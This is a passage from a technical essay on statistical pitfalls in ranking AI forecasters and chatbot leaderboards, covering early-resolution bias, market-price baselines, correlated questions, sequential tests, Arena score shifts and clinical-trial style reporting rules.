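A confidence sequence can't correct this. Its guarantee requires each new result to be a fair draw given the earlier ones, but every question that resolves before the deadline resolves "yes". An anytime-valid test that takes the questions in the order they resolve can declare B the better forecaster after the 14th "yes".

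Questions in real benchmarks have different deadlines, which weakens the bias but doesn't remove it. If the 100 deadlines are spread evenly over the year, and each event is equally likely on any day before its own deadline, B still leads on average for about seven months. At midyear, about 42% of the resolved questions are "yes", so A scores 0.258 and B scores 0.25.

Evaluators can fix this by scoring whole groups of questions by scheduled deadline. At midyear, the evaluator scores every question that was due by then and holds back the early "yes" answers to questions due later. On average, 30% of the questions in such a group resolve "yes", so A correctly leads with a score of 0.21. The drawback is that the evaluator has to ignore some answers that are already known.

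*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) recommends this rule. Lehmann simulated 100,000 events and a perfect forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. At every date before the last deadline, this forecaster's probabilities looked too low. In data from Metaculus, 35 of 2,018 resolved questions had deadlines still in the future. Including them made events appear 1.47 percentage points more frequent for the same forecasts. The effect was small because nearly all the questions had passed their deadlines, which won't be true of a benchmark only a few months old.

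When deadlines are long, the rule delays scoring for years. In 2008, the US Geological Survey published probabilities of earthquakes in California over the next 30 years, which nobody can score until 2038. Lehmann's solution is to ask forecasters for a probability for each year, so that evaluators can score the years that are over. ForecastBench does something similar with its dataset questions, which it generates from databases. Each question has up to eight resolution dates, from a week to ten years ahead, and ForecastBench scores each forecast against the value on its date, so neither a yes nor a no can be settled early. The bias can still affect the other half of the benchmark, which comes from prediction markets.

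Researchers who don't want to wait for questions to resolve often run a backtest, in which they give a model only old information and ask about events whose outcomes are already known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a question that resolves early can give away its answer in such a test. One dataset of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024 asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Only a "yes" could have been known by January 2024, so the answer can be deduced with certainty from the date of the test. At least 3.8% of that dataset and at least 10% of another consisted of questions that had resolved early or were trivial for this reason. Paleka and colleagues would keep only questions for which every possible answer could be verified by the evaluation date.

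Early resolution can also reward dishonest forecasts. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes sites that average a forecaster's score over the time until the question resolves. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in the first two weeks of a year and can't happen later. If it happens, the early forecast determines the whole score, and if it doesn't, that forecast counts for only two weeks out of 52. Under this rule, an early forecast of 74% earns the best expected score. A developer who wants to lead a new leaderboard in its first weeks has a similar reason to exaggerate.

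### Market prices as provisional answers

Evaluators can also avoid the bias by scoring open questions provisionally. ForecastBench originally compared each forecast on an open market question with the previous day's crowd forecast, and replaced that score when the question resolved, according to the benchmark's founding paper. The reasoning was that crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as the resolution date nears.

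If the crowd's probability q is accurate, this works very well for comparing two models. The gap between forecasts a and b is

(a − q)² − (b − q)² = a² − b² − 2q(a − b).

Since q isn't squared on the right-hand side, replacing the unknown outcome with its true probability leaves the expected gap unchanged. At midyear in the earlier example, each of the 85 open questions has an 18% chance of ending in "yes". If we score the open questions against that probability and include the 15 resolved ones, A scores 0.086 and B scores 0.126. A leads by 0.04, which will also be the gap in the final scores.

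Provisional scoring can misrank models when one forecasts more accurately than the crowd. Suppose an event has a true probability of 80% and the market price implies 60%. A model that copies the price gets a perfect provisional score of 0, while a model that forecasts 80% gets 0.04. After resolution, their expected scores are 0.20 and 0.16, which puts the more accurate model ahead. Until the price moves, the ranking favours whichever model agrees with the market, so it is least reliable for testing whether AI can beat the market.

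Provisional scores also make forecasts look too accurate. A forecast of 50% on a question priced at 50% scores 0 while the question is open and 0.25 once it resolves. In the original paper, which mixed resolved and open questions, the superforecasters' average score on market questions was 0.074. By August 2026, their average on the 57 market questions that had resolved was 0.083, according to Dominus.

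Copying market prices was common. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, report that GPT-4.5 led all other models on ForecastBench's market questions in autumn 2025. Its prompts included the market prices, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. On 26 of 122 questions, it submitted the exact market price.

For each question, ForecastBench now subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, using the market price on the day forecasts were due. A forecaster who copies that price exactly scores zero, and only one who improves on it scores below zero. This is close to what Paleka and colleagues recommend, measuring a model's edge over the crowd.

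Dominus calculated that, under this rule, a model that copied the price in its prompt would have scored 70.9 on market questions. ForecastBench converts its results to the Brier Index, where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% gives 50. The benchmark's own test models had a median of 51.5 on market questions when their prompts left out the prices and 68.1 when they included them. The price in the prompt was ten days old by the due date, so a model that looked up the current one could do slightly better than 70.9. Of the 527 forecasters tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, even after correcting for the number of tests.

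Dominus describes the market scores as covering resolved questions and mentions no rule for holding back those that resolve early. If there is no such rule, the scores again have the early-resolution bias. Subtracting the market's score doesn't remove the bias, because it lowers both models' scores by the same amount. With a market price of 30% in the original example, B would appear to beat the market by 0.24 per question at midyear.

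According to Metaculus' *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking*, bots have to answer before the site reveals the community's prediction, so they can't copy it. This keeps the comparison with humans fair, although a bot may still find a market price for a similar question elsewhere.

### Questions with a common cause

In September 2024, many questions about American politics in 2025 depended on who would win the presidential election. Paleka and colleagues use this case to explain how a benchmark can reward overconfidence.

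Suppose 100 questions depend on an election that either party could win with equal probability. If party X wins, each event has a 90% chance of happening, and if it loses, 10%. A cautious model answers 50% to every question. A bold model assumes that X will win and answers 90%. Their expected Brier scores are:

| Election result | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| X wins | 0.25 | 0.09 |
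| X loses | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.41 |

The bold model is much worse on average but comes out ahead half the time. If party X wins, a test that treats the 100 questions as independent will typically give a z of about 6.7 in the bold model's favour. If ten rival models each pick a party at random, the cautious model comes first only if all ten guess wrong, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. Paleka and colleagues don't know whether current models behave this way, but they quote the winner of a 2022 human contest who did so deliberately.

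The number of questions can therefore greatly overstate the amount of evidence. Prophet Arena is a live benchmark that takes its events from prediction markets. Its paper, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), reports 1,367 resolved events covering 72,136 markets, or about 53 per event. If the events are the same size and the score differences between two models have a correlation of 0.1 within each event, those markets carry as much information as about 11,600 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is about 2,700. Similarly, the 1,610 test questions in *AIA Forecaster*, which describes an AI forecasting system, come from asking 322 questions on five dates each.

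Evaluators can treat all questions about one event as a single block, as BB-EDGE does with linked questions in a dialogue. But a pandemic or a fall in share prices can affect questions that seem unrelated. Paleka and colleagues therefore suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own starting date, so that one election affects the results of only one period.

Evidence then builds up slowly. In the example, if an anytime-valid test treats each election as one block, its wealth grows by at most about 29% when the bold model guesses right and the model's scores match the table. The model would have to be right in twelve elections in a row for the test's wealth to reach 20 units.

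### Models that answered different questions

A model released this month can't forecast last year's events, so a long-running benchmark has to compare models that answered different questions. An average Brier score would favour whichever model had the easier questions.

ForecastBench measures the difficulty of market questions by the market's own error. The superforecasters' 57 resolved questions were hard, with a market error of 0.1003. Subtracting that from the superforecasters' error of 0.0830 gives them an adjusted score of −0.0173.

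Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from the scores of the forecasters who answered them. It assumes that each score is the sum of the forecaster's general accuracy, the question's difficulty and noise. Bastani and colleagues concede that this method is less reliable when forecasters have few questions in common. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had none in common, so they could only be compared indirectly, through models that shared questions with both. If the comparison between each side and the shared models has an error of ±0.02, the indirect comparison has an error of about ±0.028.

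The market adjustment also favours forecasters who receive hard questions. Dominus found that when the market's error rises by 0.05, the average forecaster's error rises by only about 0.034. Two equally good forecasters could therefore score 0.016 apart because one had harder questions, a gap nearly as large as the superforecasters' margin over the market. Adjusting for the superforecasters' own mix of questions would improve their score by only 0.0006, because strong forecasters gain less from hard questions and their set had more of some favourable kinds of question and fewer of others.

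Metaculus awards points for beating the other participants on each question and ranks bots by their total. It reports that in the spring 2026 tournament, a bot called futuresearch had an average score high enough for the top five but came 41st because it answered only 51 of the 297 questions. Ranking by total reduces the benefit of a lucky streak on a few questions, but it also puts good bots that join late at a disadvantage, so the ranking partly measures participation.

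On FutureX, a benchmark with a new set of questions every week, an agent's results depend on which weeks it enters. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) reports three weekly rounds from September 2026. Comparisons with another agent should use the same three weeks.

### How long benchmarks wait

In FutureX, developers submit forecasts every Wednesday and receive results about two weeks later. The overall score gives 10% weight to the easiest of four levels and 40% to the hardest, which consists of open-ended questions about volatile quantities. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) bases its main results on the questions in each weekly set that have resolved. This is harmless if every question in the set is due that week, but a question with a later deadline could bring back the early-resolution bias.

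Prophet Arena asks for forecasts at several points before an event resolves and scores them afterward. Markets on whether something will happen by a deadline can cause the bias, but sports results and scheduled announcements can't because their dates are fixed.

ForecastBench adds a system to its preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 of the system's dataset questions have resolved, typically after ten days, and to its main leaderboard after 50 days. In the original design, the shortest forecast horizons were 7 and 30 days. If these horizons haven't changed, a preliminary ranking after ten days uses only one-week forecasts, and a dataset ranking after 50 days includes no forecasts of three months or more.

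In March 2026, four models from Google DeepMind ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. By mid-April, after more questions had resolved, only one still did. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the outcome, calls this "noise in a small sample" in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Noise is a likely explanation, but the models may also have been worse at longer forecasts, which resolve later.

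The Forecasting Research Institute says its analysis suggests that these early results are robust. Dominus's summary of that analysis is less reassuring about market questions. After 50 days, about 70% of the models in the top quarter keep their place.

On the main leaderboard, the superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 in April. An entry from the company Cassi AI, dated May 10, passed them on June 29, as soon as it was 50 days old and could be listed. By August it led by 76.6 to 75.6. The superforecasters' score had fallen by 4.7 points, although their forecasts dated from 2024. It fell because the conversion to the Brier Index depends on the average difficulty of all resolved market questions, and those had become harder. The conversion affects all forecasters equally, so it didn't cause the change of leader.

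Metaculus runs its main tournament in seasons of about four months and compares bots with its professional forecasters after the questions have resolved. Most questions in the spring 2026 tournament were due by May 8, and Metaculus (2026) allowed until May 31 for late ones. A single comparison at the end of a season is what an ordinary confidence interval is designed for, and Metaculus publishes one:

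| Season | Shared questions | Bot team's average score against the professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 93 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | 99 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The bots' score relative to the professionals improved by about 19 points between these seasons, with an interval of roughly ±9. This improvement is well supported, but earlier claims of progress were not. After its tournament in the last quarter of 2024, Metaculus wrote that the bots were closing the gap, citing a rise in their score from −11.3 to −8.9. That change wasn't statistically significant, and the professionals clearly won the next two tournaments.

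The remaining gap is too small for these tournaments to measure. In summer 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points. If scores vary as much as they did that spring, the tournaments would need about 19,000 shared questions, or more than 60 years, to produce an interval narrow enough to exclude zero.

People also announce results before a season is over. FutureSearch (2026), a developer of forecasting agents, wrote that its agent was first of 163 bots in the summer 2026 tournament "at the time of writing". Metaculus also has a separate leaderboard that ranks AI models as open questions resolve (Metaculus, *FutureEval*, 2026). Both rankings are vulnerable to repeated looks and early resolution. Lehmann notes that Metaculus already corrects its public track record for early resolution, and the same correction would suit these standings.

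### What the claims of parity rest on

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI models had likely reached parity with superforecasters. The p-values did not rule out a modest human lead, and the human side of the comparison was small. By August, it consisted of 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved dataset questions, and each group counted for half of the overall score.

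Even 521 overstates the amount of independent evidence. The superforecasters received 200 questions, 90 of them from markets, so the 521 must come from about 110 dataset questions, most of them scored at four or five dates. A forecaster who misjudges the trend in a conflict will probably be wrong at several of those dates.

The announcement also highlighted that an AI system had ranked above the superforecasters on market questions for the first time. By Dominus's figures, Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220 (interval −0.0403 to −0.0055) and the superforecasters' was −0.0173 (interval −0.0354 to −0.0016). Cassi's lead is about 0.005, with an uncertainty of ±0.024. The superforecasters' questions also had two years to resolve, while Cassi's had three months at most, so early "yes" answers may make up a larger share of Cassi's results. This could have helped or hurt Cassi, depending on how its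 probabilities compared with the market's.

In 2025, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on two ForecastBench rounds, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters, but as Metaculus's review *AI forecasting in 2026* explains, this was a backtest on rounds that had already resolved. In a live test, the system forecast only 64 markets, which its developers said were too few to distinguish its performance from the market consensus. The developers' ForecastBench data also included market questions with resolution dates as late as 2050. Any score for such a question in 2025 must have come from an early resolution or a provisional price.

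The Metaculus review, published before the July announcement, concluded that leaked answers or statistical noise could still explain every claim of parity with superforecasters. Later evidence from Metaculus's tournaments makes rough parity with professional forecasters more plausible, at least on questions that resolve within a few months.

### Comparing two forecasters at any time

Anytime-valid methods can handle repeated looks at the results if the evaluator takes the questions in order of their deadlines. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, construct e-values for comparing two probability forecasters.

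With the Brier score, two forecasts have the same expected score if the event's true probability is halfway between them. For forecasts of 0.3 and 0.5, that point is 0.4. If the probability is 0.4 or lower, B is no better than A. A gambler who wants to show that B is better can therefore bet on "yes" at odds that are fair for 0.4. If the gambler trusts B's forecast of 0.5, wealth changes by these factors:

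- "yes": 0.5/0.4 = 1.25
- "no": 0.5/0.6 = 0.83.

If the evaluator scores questions in the order they resolve, the gambler passes 20 units at the 14th "yes", which produces the false declaration from the first example. If the evaluator waits for the deadline and shuffles the questions, the gambler ends with about 0.002 units. A gambler who backs A instead ends with about 9 units, so 100 questions provide evidence for the right model but not enough to declare it the winner. Reaching 20 units would take about 140 questions on average.

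Such a test can reject the hypothesis that B is never better than A even when A is the better forecaster overall. Suppose B is better on economics and A is better on politics by a wider margin. A gambler who bets on B only when the question is about economics will make enough money for the test to reject that hypothesis.

Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, test the claim that matters for a ranking, which is whether one forecaster is better on average. They estimate the running average

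Δₜ = (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₜ) / t,

where δᵢ is the expected difference between the two scores on question i, given what was known before its outcome. Their confidence sequence for this average doesn't assume that the gap stays constant or that the questions resemble each other, so the result describes the questions asked so far and makes no promise about later ones.

Their intervals are narrower when the score differences vary less, which is a great advantage here. The difference between two Brier scores can be anywhere from −1 to 1. An interval that allowed for the full range would be about ±0.10 after 1,000 questions, five times the 0.02 gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. If the differences have a standard deviation of only 0.1, an adaptive interval can be about ±0.01.

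*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) provides e-values for checking whether events happen as often as a single forecaster predicts. Such a test can't replace a comparison of scores. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, someone who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but provides no useful information.

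#### Forecasts that overlap in time

Multiplying e-values requires each bet to be fair given everything known when the next one starts. This condition fails when a benchmark collects new forecasts before the old ones have resolved. If a model makes a three-week forecast every week, three forecasts are always open, and the same news can affect all of them.

The evaluator can split the weekly forecasts into three series, one for weeks 1, 4, 7 and so on, one for weeks 2, 5, 8, and one for weeks 3, 6, 9. Within a series, each forecast resolves before the next begins, so multiplying is valid. The evaluator then averages the three products.

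Before a forecast resolves, news may show that it will fail, and a gambler who stops then keeps wealth they were about to lose. An evaluator who decides to stop should therefore accept no new forecasts, wait for the open ones to resolve, and only then check whether the average has reached 20 units. To declare a winner without waiting, the evaluator can require a single series to reach 60 units, which is 20 for each of the three series.

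ForecastBench starts a new round every two weeks, so 90-day forecasts need seven series. Dominus's data has 33 rounds, which gives each series only four or five. Questions in the same round share the same news, so the evaluator might treat each round as one block. In that case, the gambler's wealth in a series would have to reach 140 units to justify declaring a winner immediately. With five rounds, the gambler would have to multiply their wealth by about 2.7 in each round.

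## When the model, the voters or the scoring change

A confidence sequence lets people check the gap between two models as often as they like, but the gap itself may change. On a leaderboard that runs for months, a developer can update the model behind a name, different people can start voting, and the organisers can change how they calculate the score.

### What an average over all votes leaves out

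Suppose model A wins 55% of its first 5,000 votes against model B and 49% of the next 5,000. On Arena's scale, A goes from 35 points ahead to 7 points behind. A has won 52% of all 10,000 votes, which gives it a 14-point lead with a z-score of 4, even though current voters slightly prefer B.

The betting version of a confidence sequence has no guarantee here, because it rules out shares permanently, which is safe only if the true share never changes. In the game for 52%, well-chosen bets would reach 20 units after about 1,700 votes on average, because A is winning 55% of votes at that point. The evaluator would then have ruled out 52%, even though that is A's average share over the 10,000 votes.

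The explicit formula from Howard and colleagues still works when A's chance of winning differs from vote to vote, but its interval then covers the running average of that chance, as Choe and Ramdas's method does for forecasts. This is because the formula limits how far A's wins can stray from the number expected. Tuned for 1,000 votes, it gives an interval of 50.4% to 53.6% at the 10,000th vote. The interval contains the true average and excludes a tie, but it also excludes A's current share of 49%.

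If A keeps winning 49% of the votes, the interval first includes a tie at about 12,000 votes, and A's average falls to 50% only at the 30,000th. A ranking based on all the votes would keep A in front for 25,000 votes after voters had begun to prefer B.

Sequential tests have the same limitation. When a gambler who bets on A reaches 20 units, the evaluator can conclude that voters preferred A during at least part of the count. To conclude that A is better today, the evaluator must also assume that nothing has changed.

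### A wider group of voters

On April 21, 2026, Arena (2026) announced that OpenAI's image generator GPT-Image-2 had taken first place with a lead of 242 points, the largest it had seen. Eight days later, *A New Top Banana* (2026), on a Duke University site, was still citing a lead of over 240 points. On May 5, Arena updated the score to reflect "performance across Arena's full user base", which implies that the launch score came from only some of its users. DataLearner's *Text-to-Image Arena 文生图模型排行榜* (2026), a copy of Arena's table, gives the scores for May 25:

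| Date | GPT-Image-2 | Runner-up (Nano Banana 2 with web search) | Gap | GPT-Image-2's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 21 | 1512 | 1270 | 242 | 80% |
| May 25 | 1388 | 1271 | 117 | 66% |

The runner-up's score barely moved, so a general shift of the scale can't explain the fall. Sampling error can't explain it either. Even if the launch score had rested on only 1,000 votes, Arena's usual minimum, its interval would have been roughly ±30 points and a confidence sequence about ±40 points. The later score would have been far outside both.

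The first score therefore probably estimates the preferences of an early group, and the second those of Arena's users in general. Arena doesn't describe the early group, and some of the fall may have come in the 20 days after the update. GPT-Image-2 ranked first on both dates, but its announced lead was twice its later one.

Arena has also deliberately changed who votes. In its video arena, members of a Discord community could once vote on videos that other people had requested. Since March 2026, only the person who wrote the prompt can vote. Earlier scores include votes from onlookers, who may have judged how a video looked without knowing what the prompt's writer wanted.

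### A different mix of questions

The votes from ordinary chats, which Arena began counting on May 12, 2026, changed the questions. Arena had been converting 10% of these chats into battles since March. It found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if the same company's model had given the earlier answers in the chat. To correct for this, Arena added two terms to the Bradley–Terry model. In simplified form, the log-odds that the left-hand model wins become

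a − b + c × d + g × s.

Here d is 1 for a vote from a converted chat and 0 otherwise. The value of s is 1 if only the left-hand model shares a company with the earlier answers, −1 if only the right-hand model does, and 0 otherwise. The fit estimates c and g together with the strengths. If equally good models win 52% of these votes when they appear on the left, c is about 0.08, and the extra wins no longer raise the models' estimated strengths.

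Arena uses the same technique to separate a model's strength from its style, such as the length of its answers and its use of headings and lists. It concedes that what to correct for is partly a matter of interpretation. For example, the company advantage is irrelevant to someone starting a new chat but would benefit a customer who uses one company's models throughout.

These corrections don't undo the change in the questions. Suppose one model leads another by 30 points on programming and trails by 10 on everything else. If programming makes up 26% of votes, the two are almost level overall. If that share rises to 40%, the first model leads by about 6 points, though neither model has changed. The scores from before and after May 12 therefore estimate preferences on different mixes of questions. Arena's changelog doesn't give the size of the shifts. Arena added the older votes gradually over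 the following month, so the mix kept changing.

An earlier redesign had a similar effect. From May 27, 2025, people could keep chatting after a vote, and the next two models received the winning answer. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that about 30% of votes came from these follow-up rounds. Including these votes lowered the scores of all Gemini models and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Gemini models did better in follow-up rounds when the earlier answers had also come from Gemini.

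LMArena uses a language model to sort prompts into categories. When it replaced that model, the share of prompts labelled as instruction-following fell sharply. In a test, 89% of the prompts that the new model put in this category belonged there, compared with only 57% for the old one. But the new model identified only 70% of the prompts that did belong, down from 89%. Instruction-following rankings from before and after the switch therefore cover different sets of prompts.

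### The same name for a different product

On July 12, 2026, Arena published new scores for Claude Fable 5 in programming, images, documents and search, counting only votes from July 1 onwards. The model had been on three of these boards since June 10, but the new scores used at most twelve days of voting. If Fable 5 stayed the same, the old and new scores estimate the same thing and dropping the June votes only made the estimate less precise, but if the model or its settings changed, the June votes were for a different version. Readers can't tell which happened, because Arena didn't give a reason for the cut or publish how much the scores shifted.

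The reason for choosing a starting date also affects the error rate. A confidence sequence that starts on July 1 keeps its guarantee if the date comes from an outside event, such as a new version of the model. Someone who picks the starting date after seeing the votes can choose a stretch that favours one side, and the guarantee doesn't cover that choice.

The service that runs a model can also affect its scores. In August 2026, Arena replaced the scores of two Cosmos3 image models hosted by the company fal.ai with scores from the models' native service. In September 2025, it had instead listed versions of Seedream 4 on different services as separate models.

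A model's name can also pass from one version to another. In March 2026, Arena added a date to the name of an older version of xAI's grok-imagine-image and gave the undated name to the latest version. A February announcement that used the undated name now appears to describe a different model.

*Arena AI Model ELO History* warns that companies may also switch a model to a compressed version to save computing power. But a wider group of users can lower a score too, as apparently happened with GPT-Image-2.

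### New definitions for agent scores

Arena's leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, ranks them partly by signals from their behaviour. Arena redefined two of these signals in autumn 2026, and the old and new scores for each measure different things.

Until September 30, the steerability score measured whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. If one model made 2 mistakes in 100 turns and fixed 1, while another made 20 and fixed 16, the first would score 50% and the second 80%, even though the second made ten times as many mistakes. The new score counts every turn that Arena can judge, so turns a model gets right the first time also count in its favour.

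On October 12, Arena replaced a score for how quickly a model recovered from failed commands with one for how often its commands fail. It also replaced the set of rules it used to detect failures with a language model that judges each command. Arena says many models' scores shifted, but the changelog doesn't show by how much or which change was responsible.

Arena promised to publish past scores recalculated under both new definitions, which is possible because the records of what the agents did still exist. Recalculating makes the new scores comparable over time, but it can't validate an old announcement, since a model that led under the old definition may never have led under the new ones.

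### When models leave the leaderboard

A retired model gets no new votes, so its score reflects the questions people asked while it was active. Singh, Nan and colleagues found that Arena had retired 205 of 243 public models without announcing it, while the official list included only 47. They then simulated how retirement affects the Bradley–Terry ranking when the questions change.

They created four models and two types of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first type but only 20% on the second. Early battles mostly used the first type, and later ones mostly used the second. When all four models stayed to the end, the ranking reflected their performance over the whole period. When D left halfway through, the same ranking method placed A and D too low and B and C too high.

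The size of the distortion depends on how much the models' strengths differ between tasks. With an even mix of the two task types, B would beat D 55% of the time, a lead of 35 points. If D had played only the first type, B's lead would be 382 points. The error spreads to other models because the Bradley–Terry model estimates some gaps through shared opponents. Singh and colleagues chose unusually large differences between the tasks, so their simulation shows that retirement can reorder a leaderboard, but not how often this has happened on Arena.

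Retirement can also leave too few connections between models. The Bradley–Terry model has a unique solution only if, however the models are split into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. In a second simulation with seven models and 2,000 battles, restricting which pairs could meet led to the four weakest being ranked in the wrong order. Arena's record could in principle become this sparse, but the researchers did not show that it had.

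Arena still uses votes against retired models because they help measure the remaining models. This is sound if the questions and voters stay the same. Since July 2025, Arena has also given more weight to rare types of battle in its data, so that models with few votes are fairly represented. This reweighting widens the intervals, and it can't show how a retired model would do on today's questions.

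Comparisons across time also need a fixed point, because Arena scores are only meaningful relative to each other. For its charts of past scores, LMArena held Mixtral 8x7B, an old open model, at 1,114 points. If Mixtral does worse against other models on new questions, every other model's score rises, even if those models perform the same as before against each other.

### Holding the target still

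Listing dated versions of a model separately prevents votes for an old version from being counted for a new one, but it leaves fewer votes for each. By the formula 681/√n, splitting 10,000 votes evenly between two versions widens each interval from about ±7 points to ±10. The voters and the questions can still change even when the version doesn't.

An evaluator can keep the mix of questions constant by calculating a score for each category and combining the scores with fixed weights. If programming always counts for 26%, a surge of programming questions makes that part of the score more precise without giving it more influence. But the overall score is noisier when a heavily weighted category receives few votes. The weights also go out of date, and the people asking questions within a category may still change.

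Time windows keep the score current by dropping old votes. A short window is imprecise and a long one lags behind. Suppose a model's true score falls steadily by 1 point for every 1,000 votes it receives:

| Votes in the window | Interval's half-width | Lag behind the current score |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 points | 5 points |
| 40,000 | 3 points | 20 points |

Windows also bring back the problem of repeated looks. Each month's votes are a new sample, so someone who tests two equal models once a month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of finding a false difference within a year. An ordinary confidence sequence doesn't help, because it is valid for a sample that only grows, and a window drops its oldest votes. An evaluator could start a new confidence sequence for each window and divide the 5% among them, but the intervals would be wider.

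Starting a separate series after a known rule change avoids mixing two quantities, but the new series begins with little data. If only the score's definition changes, the evaluator can recalculate old results without losing any data, as Arena did in October 2025 when it narrowed its programming category. New voters are harder to handle because the evaluator cannot go back and ask them about earlier answers.

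### Detecting a change nobody announced

If two intervals from the same confidence sequence don't overlap, that is a simple warning sign that the true share has changed. If the share is constant, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%. In the example where the share falls from 55% to 49%, it would typically happen after about 13,000 votes, 8,000 of them cast after the change. The method is slow because the first 5,000 votes keep pulling up the average.

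E-detectors, which Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo introduced in 2022, avoid this by adding a new gambler at every vote. Each gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that A's share has fallen. Those who join after the change carry no losses from before it. The evaluator adds up all the gamblers' wealth and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, such as 100,000 units.

If A's share hasn't fallen, none of the gamblers can expect a profit, so the expected total after n votes is at most n. The average wait for a false alarm is therefore at least 100,000 votes. This guarantee is weaker than a 5% limit on ever making an error, because a detector that runs indefinitely will usually raise a false alarm eventually.

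The delay depends on which claim the evaluator monitors. If A's share falls to 49% and the gamblers choose the ideal stakes for that share, the approximate delays are:

| Claim under watch | Average votes until the alarm |
|---|---|
| A still wins at least 55% | 800 |
| A still wins at least 52.8%, the lower end of its interval after 5,000 votes | 1,800 |
| A still wins at least 50% | 13,000 |

A detector can therefore show quickly that an announced lead has shrunk, but takes far longer to show that the leader has fallen slightly behind. In practice the evaluator knows neither the original share nor the new one exactly, so the second row is more realistic than the first. Mixing several stakes adds to the delay.

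Even 1,800 votes is far more than an average pair of models on Arena's text board has received, so an arena would need to pool each model's votes against all its opponents and check whether the model wins less often than the scores predict. With one detector per model, each vote counts in two detectors, so false alarms could occur as often as once per 50,000 votes. At that rate, there would be about 185 false alarms over the text board's 9.2 million votes.

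An alarm also doesn't show what caused the shift. If many models' results shift at once, the most likely cause is a change in the voters, the questions or the scoring. If only one model's results shift, that suggests an update or a new host, but a change in voters may also be the cause. GPT-Image-2's score fell while its closest rival's didn't change, and Arena attributed the new score to a broader set of users. To tell these causes apart, the evaluator could give the model the same stored questions before and after the alarm and have the same people compare the answers.

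## Reporting rules that evaluation bodies could adopt

Drug regulators faced this problem decades before chatbot rankings existed. A company testing a drug also wants good results early and can check its data repeatedly as they accumulate, so regulators make it commit to a plan before the first patient enrols.

### What clinical trials require

In 1998 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which drug regulators and manufacturers agree on common rules, set the basic requirement for interim looks at trial data in a guideline called E9. The trial's sponsor, usually a drug company, must plan every look in advance, describe it in the protocol and keep the results confidential.

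ICH is now drafting another guideline, E20, on adaptive trials, which can stop early or change course according to a plan. Under FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), the draft that the US Food and Drug Administration released for comment, sponsors would have to specify the number and timing of looks at the data, the rule for acting on each look, the estimand and the method of analysis before the trial begins. They would also have to correct the estimated effect for the possibility of an early stop. The FDA marks the draft "not for implementation". In June 2026, ICH adopted only one guideline in final form, on good clinical practice, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026). Patra and Jha, who review the literature up to October 2026, still describe E20 as a draft. The FDA's own guidance on adaptive trials dates from 2019.

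Under E20, a committee of outsiders with no conflict of interest and no part in running the trial sees the interim results and applies the stopping rule, while the sponsor doesn't learn which treatment is ahead. This secrecy protects the trial, because doctors who hear of a disappointing early result may enrol fewer patients or different ones. An arena can show live standings more safely than a trial can, because voters don't know which models they are judging and a public table can hardly sway their votes.

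Medical journals also have rules for the final report. Under CONSORT, the usual checklist for trial reports, authors should explain any interim analyses and stopping guidelines. A 2020 extension for adaptive trials adds the decisions made after each interim analysis and the interim results behind them.

These rules haven't made published trials fully reliable. Patra and Jha cite an analysis of 23,551 randomised trials. It found that, for the p-values authors most often report as significant, the estimated effects are too large on average and the 95% intervals contain the true effect only about 90% of the time. A stopping plan limits the error within one trial, but it can't prevent readers from hearing more about the trials that succeeded.

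### What AI evaluation guidance asks for

The most recent official guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The guidance advises outside evaluators to report standard errors or intervals, estimate in advance how many questions they need, label versions and keep full logs. It also describes preregistration as best practice, with evaluators agreeing on the experiments, and even on a draft of the report, before they start work on the model.

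The guidance has no rule on repeated looks or on when to stop, and the interpretation of results is outside its scope. Some of its practical advice encourages extra looks. Under this advice, evaluators begin with small runs, check that scores are roughly as expected, and alternate between small and larger runs until they are confident the setup works. They also compare early results with the developer's published score and investigate large discrepancies. These checks are a sensible way to find bugs, but an evaluator who searches for bugs only when a score looks too low will push the final score upwards.

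The network's main safeguard is to keep separate questions for the final score. It suggests using 2–5 questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the rest for tuning the setup, and the other 20–30%, unseen during tuning, for the result. The smaller final set makes the score less precise: on a benchmark with 1,000 questions, 200–300 questions give an interval of about ±6 or ±7 percentage points for a score near 50%, compared with ±3 for the full set. The 2–5 exploratory questions are also far too few for the comparison with the developer's score. If a model gets 60% right overall, its score on five questions has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points.

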